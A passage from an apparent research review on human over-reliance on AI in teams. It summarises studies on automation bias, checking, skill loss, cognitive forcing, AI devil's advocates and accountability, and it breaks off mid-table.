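Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback. In those, people working with AI did 0.12 SD better than the better of the human or AI alone, compared with 0.17 SD worse in the rest. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 SD better with feedback and 0.31 SD worse without it). However,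 none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so something else about these studies may explain the difference.

This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but many office workers have the same handicap. In the clinic software team, the researcher might never have connected the clinics' later complaints to her summary.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. They had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the results, and the system will keep adding new studies.

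| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 SD | +0.53 SD |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 SD | −0.35 SD |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The pattern also appeared in an almost entirely new set of studies, which is evidence against the idea that more capable AI will close the gap by itself. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation. The 171 results are a small part of the 1,955 collected, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably includes few of the newest models.

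### Consultants and recruiters

The 2023 experiment with 758 consultants is still the best-known example of professionals relying on an AI outside its abilities. On one business case, consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely than the control group to reach the correct answer. Kalman and Wan report that the shortfall was 13 points for those who had only the tool and 24 points for those who had also been given an overview of how to write prompts. Perhaps the overview made them more confident in GPT-4 without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

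The researchers had chosen the case because GPT-4 handled it badly, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such failures happen at work, but it does show that skilled people can miss them. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, cite it as evidence that workers struggle to tell which tasks are within an AI's abilities. A current model might well solve the same case, but workers would still need to watch for failures on other tasks.

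Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who led that experiment, had earlier tested whether people pay less attention when their AI is better. For his 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, he asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and varied the accuracy of the algorithm that advised them. Recruiters with the more accurate AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the less accurate one. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to simply accept the AI's recommendation.

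The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose one AI is right 75% of the time, and its users stay alert, accepting 90% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice. Together they are right 85% of the time. A second AI is right 85% of the time, but its users relax, accepting 95% of its right advice and 80% of its wrong advice. Together they are right about 84% of the time, despite the better AI. These numbers are invented. Also, the recruiters used a predictive algorithm that, unlike a chatbot, couldn't explain its advice in conversation.

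### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments differ on how well people catch an AI's errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where a person's judgement should be most useful. The AI got 46 of them right. When people saw the model's top two answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on those 46 questions but didn't change significantly on the others, where they needed to correct the AI. They adopted wrong AI answers more often than not, but since their accuracy on those questions didn't fall significantly, many people would presumably have got them wrong without the AI too.

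*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that some kinds of AI assistance made raters less accurate at checking facts than they were on their own. The raters tended to over-rely on the AI when they saw its confidence, or its evidence and reasoning, alongside its verdict. Seeing the verdict alone didn't lower their accuracy significantly. Supporting material may make a wrong verdict more persuasive, at least to people who don't check it.

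Expertise offers some protection against an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about teaching with help from an AI. When the AI suggested the wrong label, tutors who saw it were wrong 66% of the time, and online workers who saw it were wrong 76% of the time. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on these questions.

The most encouraging result comes from legal work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns rulings that courts make when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers who used AI caught most of its mistakes and were generally more accurate than unassisted reviewers or the AI alone. They accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unassisted reviewers got right, but they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. The reviewers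 assessed each legal requirement separately, which may have made errors easier to see than in a long summary.

Checking works differently when AI agents do most of the work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which one person worked with a lead agent and several specialised ones. The person detected 12% of the specialised agents' errors in two of the experiments and 26% in the other. These low rates don't necessarily show over-reliance, because the agents caught many errors themselves and each error needs catching only once. However, nobody can count the errors that both the person and the agents missed.

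Counting the problems the person caught may also understate how much those catches mattered. In one case, the person noticed that the measurements had come to favour one type of structure in the sample over another. This led two of the agents to find and correct a bias in how they were collecting data.

### Do groups catch more errors?

Groups don't believe everything an AI tells them. In the pilot experiment, most teams with a partly informed chatbot rejected its wrong advice. It is less clear whether groups do this better than individuals.

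*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with groups. In the study, 326 online workers in the US predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, after seeing predictions from COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US states have used for this purpose. Some people decided alone, while others discussed each case in a chatroom in groups of three and had to agree. Everyone had practised on earlier cases and learned how often COMPAS was right.

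Groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and were no more accurate. Judging from the chat logs, this may be because members used the AI's prediction as a starting point for their own and let it break the tie when they disagreed. Groups whose members judged cases in different ways relied on COMPAS less, but they weren't more accurate either.

It isn't surprising that accuracy didn't differ, because COMPAS was right on only 57% of the cases. If a group accepts both right and wrong advice ten percentage points more often than an individual, it gains 5.7 points of accuracy from the right advice and loses 4.3 from the wrong, a net gain of 1.4 points. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same increase in acceptance would raise accuracy by eight points. Following the AI more can therefore help a group on average, even though the group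 will question fewer of the AI's errors.

*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) found that groups were misled less by AI than individuals were. In the study, 46 master's students worked on logic puzzles in person, either alone or in groups of four. The AI was a mock-up with scripted answers, which were right for the first nine puzzles, to build the students' trust, and wrong for six of the remaining ten. Groups finished with 75% to 79% of answers right, compared with 69% for individuals with AI and 68% for the AI itself.

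The groups' advantage over the AI could be due to chance, because there were only six groups by the paper's count, although its statistics imply seven. These groups may also have done better than those predicting reoffending because someone who solves a puzzle can prove the answer to the others, which isn't possible in a chatroom when the question is whether a defendant will reoffend.

*Check the box!* describes a flight-simulation study in which crews were as likely as people flying alone to make errors by following automation, even though crews train to cross-check each other.

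Adding people helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people diagnosed cancer separately and researchers then combined their diagnoses. People without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average, and their combined diagnoses were right 70.5% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the combined figure would have been 75.6%. People who had AI during the task made more varied errors and gained more from combining their diagnoses. This is hopeful, but a chatbot that gives everyone the same plausible answer may not have the same effect as a predictive tool for diagnosis.

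### Quiz teams, in person and online

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied teams under more favourable conditions. In two quiz tournaments, one in person and one online, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AIs, with explanations and confidence scores, before making a final choice.

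The teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Someone who always picked the right AI when either was right would have scored only 77.6%, so this is a clear case of complementarity. However, the question writers had aimed for questions that neither people nor AI could easily answer alone.

Gor and colleagues report that teams dropped a right answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right AI answer. The 1.7% covers only cases where the team started with a right answer. In half of all cases the players had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had, and they then took an AI's answer 96% of the time. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of these cases. Many of those errors would count towards *b* in the formula, although a team with no idea of the answer could hardly have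 caught them.

Teams found agreement especially persuasive. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time. When one AI backed a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Colleagues who compare answers from their private AI assistants run the same risk.

The researchers found no significant differences between in-person and online teams in accuracy or in how often they switched to an AI's answer. Few studies test the effect of distance directly, but this one had only nine teams, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Team members also saw the same AI answers at the same time and discussed them, whereas colleagues who pass documents between time zones usually do neither.

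### When everyone assumes a colleague has checked

If one checker finds 70% of errors, two who work independently should find 91% between them (1 − 0.3²). *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) uses this calculation to explain why hospitals and airports have two people check the same thing. It then tests social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a team than alone, which can undermine this benefit. People are more prone to social loafing when nobody can tell who did what.

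*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found that people can loaf when they share the job of monitoring an automated system. Participants who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks than those working alone and each found 25% fewer failures, so two people together did no better than one. Those who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as carefully as people working alone, so the problem seems to have been motivation.

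In distributed teams, colleagues more often check work one after another. Cymek's participants searched images for rare targets, much as radiologists look for tumours. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 in pairs. When the second person couldn't see the first one's marks, neither partner reduced their effort, and people in pairs searched for longer than people working alone. When the second person could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching than the first. Pairs still found more targets than individuals in both experiments.

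Cymek also describes an earlier experiment in which people checked documents for errors. When a highly reliable colleague had already checked a document, the second reader spent less time on it and missed more errors. This didn't happen when the first reader was less reliable. The readers had no AI, but a colleague's fluent AI-assisted report may look like a highly reliable person's work, whether or not the colleague read it closely.

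No experiment seems to have tested whether members of remote teams check AI output less because they can't see each other checking. The evidence from pairs suggests that distance could make checking either more or less thorough. People who know nothing about a colleague's check may do their own thoroughly, as Cymek's participants did. But remote colleagues often get some signal, such as a note that someone has "reviewed" a document, and they have no way to tell whether the reviewer spent an hour on it or skimmed it.

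A team could miss many more errors if each member assumes that the others have checked. In a hypothetical example, a person with sole responsibility for a document has a 60% chance of catching an error in it. Three such people working independently would have a 94% chance of catching it between them. If each assumes that the other two have checked, and so has only a 20% chance of catching it, the three together have a 49% chance, which is lower than that of one responsible person.

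The clinic software team failed to catch the faulty summary in this way, because the researcher's teammates had reason to think she had compared it with her interviews.

Research on people who supervise machines from a distance gives some indirect support. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on controlling ships remotely, describes operators who become complacent and take in less of the raw information. They may miss a problem because the automation didn't flag it, or follow an incorrect instruction from the automation. These operators are far from the ship but not necessarily from each other, so the comparison with distributed teams is loose.

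### Losing the skill to check

Over-reliance causes harm when someone accepts a wrong answer. Skill loss, by contrast, builds up over months and may stay hidden while the AI works, so researchers have to take the AI away to measure it. Most of the experiments above didn't do this, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their 2026 estimates don't show how AI affects learning or skill retention.

The best-known evidence from practice comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres adopted the AI to 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so differences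 between patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop, but it concerned experienced doctors doing their normal work.

Relying on AI can also keep people from learning a skill. In a randomised experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 mostly junior software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. This supports the worry that juniors who direct AI from the start won't learn enough to supervise it, though a quiz taken straight after a short task doesn't show what they would know after a year.

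AI doesn't always have this effect. In *Tool and Trainer?*, people who had AI help only while training later diagnosed 71.0% of cases correctly without it, compared with 67.8% for people who had never had it. They may have learned from comparing their own judgements with the AI's. The colonoscopy doctors, by contrast, had AI during their normal work, where it was meant to find growths, not to teach.

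Loss of skill makes over-reliance worse. If the careful checkers in the earlier table gradually go from accepting 30% of a good AI's errors to 60%, their accuracy falls from 92.5% to 89.5%, below that of the AI they are supposed to correct. They will also do badly when the AI isn't available. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes people whose skills have weakened and who are unprepared to take over when automation hands control back to them. In a distributed team, this could happen when an AI service fails while the one colleague who still knows how to do the job is asleep.

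### Feeling dependent on AI

Surveys can also show whether people think they rely on AI too much. GoTo, which sells communication and IT support software, surveyed 2,500 employees and IT leaders for a 2026 report. According to *Is AI making employees less able?* (Davison, 2026), 50% of employees said they relied on AI too much, 30% felt they couldn't function without it, and 39% thought it was eroding their skills.

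These answers can't replace measurements of behaviour. People may feel dependent on a tool they use well, or see no reason to feel over-reliant because they never notice its errors. In the same survey, 80% of employees said they weren't using AI to its full potential, and 43% had used AI-generated content despite suspecting that it was poor or contained errors. The second figure is more informative because it at least describes something they did. It also suggests that some errors get through even when people have doubts about them.

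*Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an experiment with about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. Some participants wrote a text themselves, some developed their own ideas with AI, and some copied and pasted its answers. Those who copied felt nearly 10% less confident in their ability to do the task without AI than those who wrote the text themselves. They still felt less confident after everyone had done a second task without AI. Using AI to develop one's own ideas had no such effect.

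The experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so it can't show whether the loss of confidence lasts. It also measured how participants rated themselves, not how well they wrote. Half an hour of copying and pasting probably didn't make them worse at writing, even if they felt less sure of their ability.

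## What has been tried against over-reliance

Most attempts to reduce over-reliance change what people see or do just before they accept an AI's answer. Researchers have tested training, group procedures and incentives much less, although these may be easier to adopt for a team that buys its AI, since it can seldom redesign the interface.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and planned pauses interrupt snap judgements.

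The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. In sessions of about 15 minutes, 199 online workers in the US looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave advice but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. These three forcing designs worked about equally well.

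| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy, and people who never saw the AI's advice still did best on the questions it got wrong. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing designs picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the advice at once. By this rough estimate, forcing designs would lower overall accuracy with any AI that is wrong less than about one time in five, which suggests that the case for them gets weaker as AI improves.

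Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) but were about as willing to use them often. They tended to prefer the designs with which they did worse when the AI was wrong. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the people who gained most were already inclined to reason things through. A researcher quoted there expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate more friction than people doing routine work.

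But professionals don't always benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing made over-reliance worse, and warns of "alert fatigue", in which physicians see so many prompts that they stop paying attention.

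AI tools now often show a plan before they start work, which lets people catch misunderstandings early. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help. In July and August 2025, 214 people in Britain and the US spent about an hour reviewing plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks. The researchers had planted errors in three of the tasks. Before judging a draft, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

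People who were asked to look for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who were asked what-if questions. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of question helps. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the results with them were worse. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found lower accuracy with the assumption questions than with no questions. Their model also reverses which tasks were harder, so it may contain a coding mistake.

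Cognitive forcing may be less suitable for writing tasks than for tasks where people choose between options. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most remedies for over-reliance target decisions, while people who write with AI want to work without interruption.

### Explanations, sources and confidence scores

An explanation gives people something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In five studies with 731 participants, cited by *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task unaided. For example, people can check a pointer to one line in an interview in seconds, but checking a page of reasoning about a dozen interviews may take as long as reading the interviews.

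Experts seem to over-rely on AI too. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the AI's advice didn't significantly protect them.

Sources seem to reduce over-reliance on language models better than explanations do. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Few people inspect the sources, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). A colleague who receives an AI-written summary full of links therefore shouldn't assume that the sender opened them.

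Several studies cited in the same paper found that people relied less on wrong answers when they could see how uncertain the AI was. An online experiment that directly compared three designs was less encouraging. Its 400 participants solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images with a permanent disclaimer, with highlighting of the words the model was uncertain about, or with advice that only implied the answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) concludes that warnings change awareness more easily than behaviour, and that friction can make people rely less on AI in general without helping them tell good advice from bad. In the reliance formula, *a* then falls along with *b*. *PaperTrail* is more favourable to disclaimers but notes that the other two designs often take extra time.

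### The Gap experiment

In the Gap experiment, which the researchers behind Microsoft's research sprint cited, Farach and colleagues tried to change how people worked with an AI tool they already had. On a training day for 388 employees, all with access to Microsoft Copilot, they formed 194 pairs and gave each pair 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company.

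In the morning, 97 pairs worked however they liked. In the afternoon, the other 97 had to meet by video on Microsoft Teams, discuss the plan, and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. The protocol was meant to keep colleagues talking to each other instead of using AI separately and merging the results.

| | Free choice (morning) | Required protocol (afternoon) |
| --- | --- | --- |
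| Pairs that produced a document | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length (words) | 740 | 454 |

Of the 165 afternoon participants whose survey answers allowed a classification, 37 followed the protocol, 77 couldn't meet their partner online, and 51 met but used Copilot separately. These were colleagues at one company on a day set aside for the exercise. A team spread over several time zones could expect at least as much trouble with a procedure that needs everyone online at once.

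Pairs that followed the protocol averaged 12.5 points, and those that met but used Copilot separately averaged 9.8. The second group had spent time on a call and still had to combine their work. Pairs that couldn't meet never used the protocol, but they still averaged only 12.3, about five points below the morning pairs for whom the researchers had the same data. They may have lost time trying to connect, or something else may have gone wrong that afternoon. Each group had only about 20 pairs, and people sorted themselves into the groups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

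The morning group had ordinary training in Copilot's features. The afternoon group learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", like a smart intern who needs context and feedback, and practised improving its answers over several prompts. Everyone then worked alone on a response to concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and energy use. In the afternoon group, 77.0% of the documents received full marks, compared with 61.8% in the morning group.

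This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers had planned to compare average scores, which didn't differ significantly (18.1 and 17.3 out of 20). They decided to count perfect scores after seeing that 68% of all documents had one. More than half of the afternoon group submitted nothing, compared with 37% of the morning group. Depending on who dropped out, the training could have lowered the chance of a perfect score by 10 percentage points or raised it by 31.

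The lower scores under the joint protocol hold up better against drop-out, but both results have other problems:

- The two groups worked at different times of day. Farach and colleagues calculate that ordinary afternoon tiredness is too small to explain the first result, but a network fault in the afternoon could have contributed.
- GPT-4o-mini graded the documents and tended to favour long ones. Allowing for length reduces the gap in the first task from 5.0 points to 3.3.
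- Human raters gave scores 4.9 points lower on average than the AI, and didn't agree well with one another.
- All the researchers worked for Microsoft, but both groups had Copilot, so the design didn't obviously favour it.

The experiment also measured document quality, not over-reliance. Copilot's output contained no planted mistakes to test who would catch them. The results are stronger evidence against imposing an untried procedure on remote pairs than for the "thought partner" training.

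### Giving an AI the job of disagreeing

Groups sometimes appoint a member as devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. People who don't believe the argument tend to make it badly, and may worry that the others will resent them. An AI could take the role without that social risk, since it has no standing in the group to lose.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) revisited the task of predicting which defendants would reoffend, on which groups had relied on AI more than individuals did, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*. They recruited 350 people online and formed 120 groups, most with three members. Each member made a prediction, saw one from an AI model called RiskComp and discussed the case by text chat before a final vote. In most groups, a devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5 argued against either RiskComp or the majority. It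 either asked three questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

Only the version that kept arguing against RiskComp significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 on a standardised scale (p = 0.047). Because four versions were tested, one result like this could easily be due to chance. None of the four versions significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions. Groups using the version that kept arguing were the most accurate, but their members gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and to the information they got from teammates.

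RiskComp was right in only about 56% of the cases, so arguing against it did little harm. If an AI is right 95% of the time, an advocate that always opposes it will argue for the wrong answer in 19 cases out of 20.

Córdova and colleagues tested a more selective GPT-5 facilitator, which argued for another candidate only when a group seemed to be agreeing too fast. Groups with a facilitator chose correctly far more often, but the AI also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members, so the effect of its objections alone is unknown. The objections evidently didn't prevent agreement, since these groups sent almost 60% more messages endorsing a choice than unassisted groups did. The study didn't test over-reliance, because the facilitator gave no recommendation based on the facts.

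How much an AI that disagrees harms group discussion seems to depend on the task. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, a contrarian AI lowered discussion quality by 0.86 SD among groups inventing a film plot, but by only about 0.12 SD among groups discussing an ethical dilemma. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) gave a similar dilemma to 217 students, some of whom had a GPT-5 teammate that posed as a person. A contrarian version modestly broadened the range of moral arguments, but students' final decisions depended mainly on their initial views.

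An AI that voices disagreement can also shield a junior colleague who disagrees with the group. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". When an AI regularly posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere became more flexible and people were more satisfied. In another version, juniors could also send the AI a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors contributed more this way but felt less safe and less satisfied. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior felt less isolated with an AI devil's advocate in the group, while another thought it wasn't worth the effort if the decision came out the same.

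### Independent judgements and a named checker

Every group predicting reoffending, with or without a devil's advocate, began with independent judgements, so Chiang and colleagues can't show whether starting this way helps. The evidence that it does comes from people working alone, such as the participants judging meals and the physicians who made their own diagnosis before seeing an AI's.

Another option is to name one person who must check each piece of AI-assisted work. Adding a lead agent helped some of the simulated groups of AI agents, but nobody seems to have run a trial of named checkers in human teams that use AI. The nearest evidence is the monitoring experiment in which people who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as carefully as people working alone. This suggests that naming a checker helps only if someone later reviews how well that person checked.

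A named checker also needs the means to do the job. According to work on medical oversight cited in *From model failure to system harm*, a clinician must not only be present but also have relevant knowledge, room to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. In the clinic software team, an engineer in Bengaluru could have been the named checker and still not known that clinics can't refill a slot at short notice.

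### What a check is worth

Researchers often plant errors to measure how well people check. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
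| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures matter to a team deciding what to check, because the value of a check depends on whether the checker would notice a mistake. If an error occurs with probability *p*, the checker catches it with probability *d*, a missed error costs *L* and the check costs *c*, then

net value of a check = p × d × L − c

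The faulty summary in the clinic software example led to nine hours (540 minutes) of rework. Suppose that one summary in ten contains such an error and that checking a summary against the interviews takes 20 minutes. Two of the detection rates in the table come from the radiologists, and the third, for a more careful checker, is invented.

| Chance of catching the error | Expected rework prevented (minutes) | Net value of the check (minutes) |
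| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 11 | −9 |
| 45% | 24 | +4 |
| 70% | 38 | +18 |

A check by someone who trusts the AI too much takes more time than it saves. Making the check easier can help as much as making the checker more careful. If the AI's summary pointed to the exact line behind each claim and the check took five minutes, even the least careful checker would save the team about six minutes per summary. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* gives another reason to make checking easier, since people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

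Teams could also plant errors to keep people alert when real mistakes are rare. If a manager plants one error in every 20 summaries and spends half an hour preparing and removing it, the work averages 1.5 minutes per summary. That time is worthwhile if it raises the chance of catching a real error by about three percentage points. But in a distributed team, a colleague in another time zone may act on a planted error before anyone removes it. People may also resent the practice unless they have agreed to it.

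Auditing means checking a random sample after the fact. It could encourage people to check their own work, and would show the team how often errors get through. But a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a careful audit of 30 summaries finds three serious errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. In the example, a 70% checker is worth having only when the error rate is above about 5%, so this audit wouldn't show whether the team should have one.

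The person doing the checking also needs time for it, and a manager who counts only finished documents gives people a reason to skip the 20-minute check. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* cites evidence that people engage more with an AI's explanations when they have something to gain from doing so. This gives some support for rewarding checks, but no published trial seems to have tested whether audits, planted errors or protected checking time reduce over-reliance in teams that use AI assistants.

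### How realistic the tests were

None of the experiments above followed an established team for weeks. The Gap employees came closest to a real team, but they spent only a day on the exercise and worked with partners the researchers had chosen.

| Remedy | Who tried it, and for how long | Effect on accepting wrong AI output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting, clicking or answering first | Individuals online, about 15 minutes | Fell from 64% to 48% |
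| Questions about the AI's plan | Individuals online, about an hour | No clear difference from no questions |
| Required joint protocol; "thought partner" training | Employees in pairs and then alone, one day | Not measured |
| AI devil's advocate against an AI's advice | Small groups online, one session | No significant change |
| Named checker, audits, planted errors, protected time | No trial found in teams using AI assistants | Unknown |

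Single-session studies could overstate or understate how well an intervention works. People may learn to click through a prompt they have seen 200 times, so an effect found on the first day may disappear within a month. But a team that reviews its missed errors every week might slowly learn which AI answers to doubt.

A company with 20 distributed teams could test whether weekly audits help by starting them in ten teams, chosen at random, and counting the errors that reached customers from all 20 over the next three months. It would also need to record the hours spent on checking, since the audited teams might let fewer errors through only because they did less other work.

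## Who answers for decisions made with AI

Even a team that checks its AI-assisted work will miss some errors. When one reaches a customer, "who is responsible?" can mean four things: who made the decision, who did the work behind it, whom people blame, and who is legally liable. Without AI, the answers usually overlap because the people who decide have also done much of the work, but using an AI co-pilot can reduce that overlap.

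In the clinic software team, suppose that the rule on late cancellations had failed in both weeks and the clinics had complained each time:

| | Without co-pilots | With co-pilots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decided the rule? | The team, after asking the researcher | Nobody knowingly; the lead passed on a rule that a co-pilot had written |
| Who did the work? | The five members | Mostly their co-pilots |
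| Whom would people blame? | Probably the researcher, who gave the answer | Perhaps the engineers, whose code failed, or the researcher, once someone traced the error |
| Who would be liable to the clinics? | The company | The company |

Only the last row stays the same. The engineers built what the specification required and could still get the first angry message.

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) describe a similar split between accountability for a decision and the authority to issue it. They interviewed 16 US workers in person, who had all used a workplace AI system for at least three months. The doctors among them got suggestions from software and made the final decision themselves. The bankers had to explain loan refusals that an automated system had issued. Lee and colleagues call the bankers' position an "accountability-authority asymmetry". A co-pilot officially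 only assists, which should put its user in the doctors' position, but a lead with ten minutes to approve a nine-page specification has about as little real say as the bankers.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes situations in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

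One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators who misread the situation. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise.

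Elish argues that blame tends to stop at the person nearest the failure, before it reaches the people who designed the system or decided how others would use it. She doesn't argue that this person is always innocent. A code reviewer who gets more AI-written changes than she can read is in a similar position. Her name is on the approval, but the record doesn't mention the manager who doubled the number of changes.

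Distance probably worsens the tendency to blame the person nearest to a software failure, although no study seems to have tested this. In a distributed team, that person may be whoever was awake at the time. As Cramton argued, distant colleagues are also quicker to blame a person's character.

Blame can also shift the other way, from people to the AI. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, quotes a manager whose organisation has an AI agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, warns that agents could become convenient to blame for bad human decisions and poor oversight. Whether people blame themselves or the AI seems to depend partly on how their organisation presents the AI.

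### Alex and ALEX-3

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether calling an AI an employee changes how managers check its work. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, of whom 30% worked fully remotely and 46% partly remotely. Of those surveyed, 23% worked for organisations that already listed AI agents on a chart of their staff or workflows.

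About a week later, the researchers asked the managers to review five documents with planted errors in 20 minutes. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents. Of those surveyed, 857 took part and 813 passed an attention check. The documents were the same for everyone in each field, but the introduction varied:

- Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents.
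- Some read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them.
- Some read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's organisation chart.

No manager worked with a real AI, so the experiment tested the effect of how AI is labelled, and its results apply to no particular model. Accounts of those results differ. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* states that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee, and O'Donnell repeats the figure. Krass reports that differences across the whole sample were not statistically significant, and that the effect appeared among managers whose organisations already had AI employees.

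The March 2026 draft paper supports Krass. The table shows how results with ALEX-3 differed from results with the AI tool, in percentage points, with the AI tool's average in brackets.

| | All managers | Managers whose organisation lists AI agents on a chart |
| --- | --- | --- |
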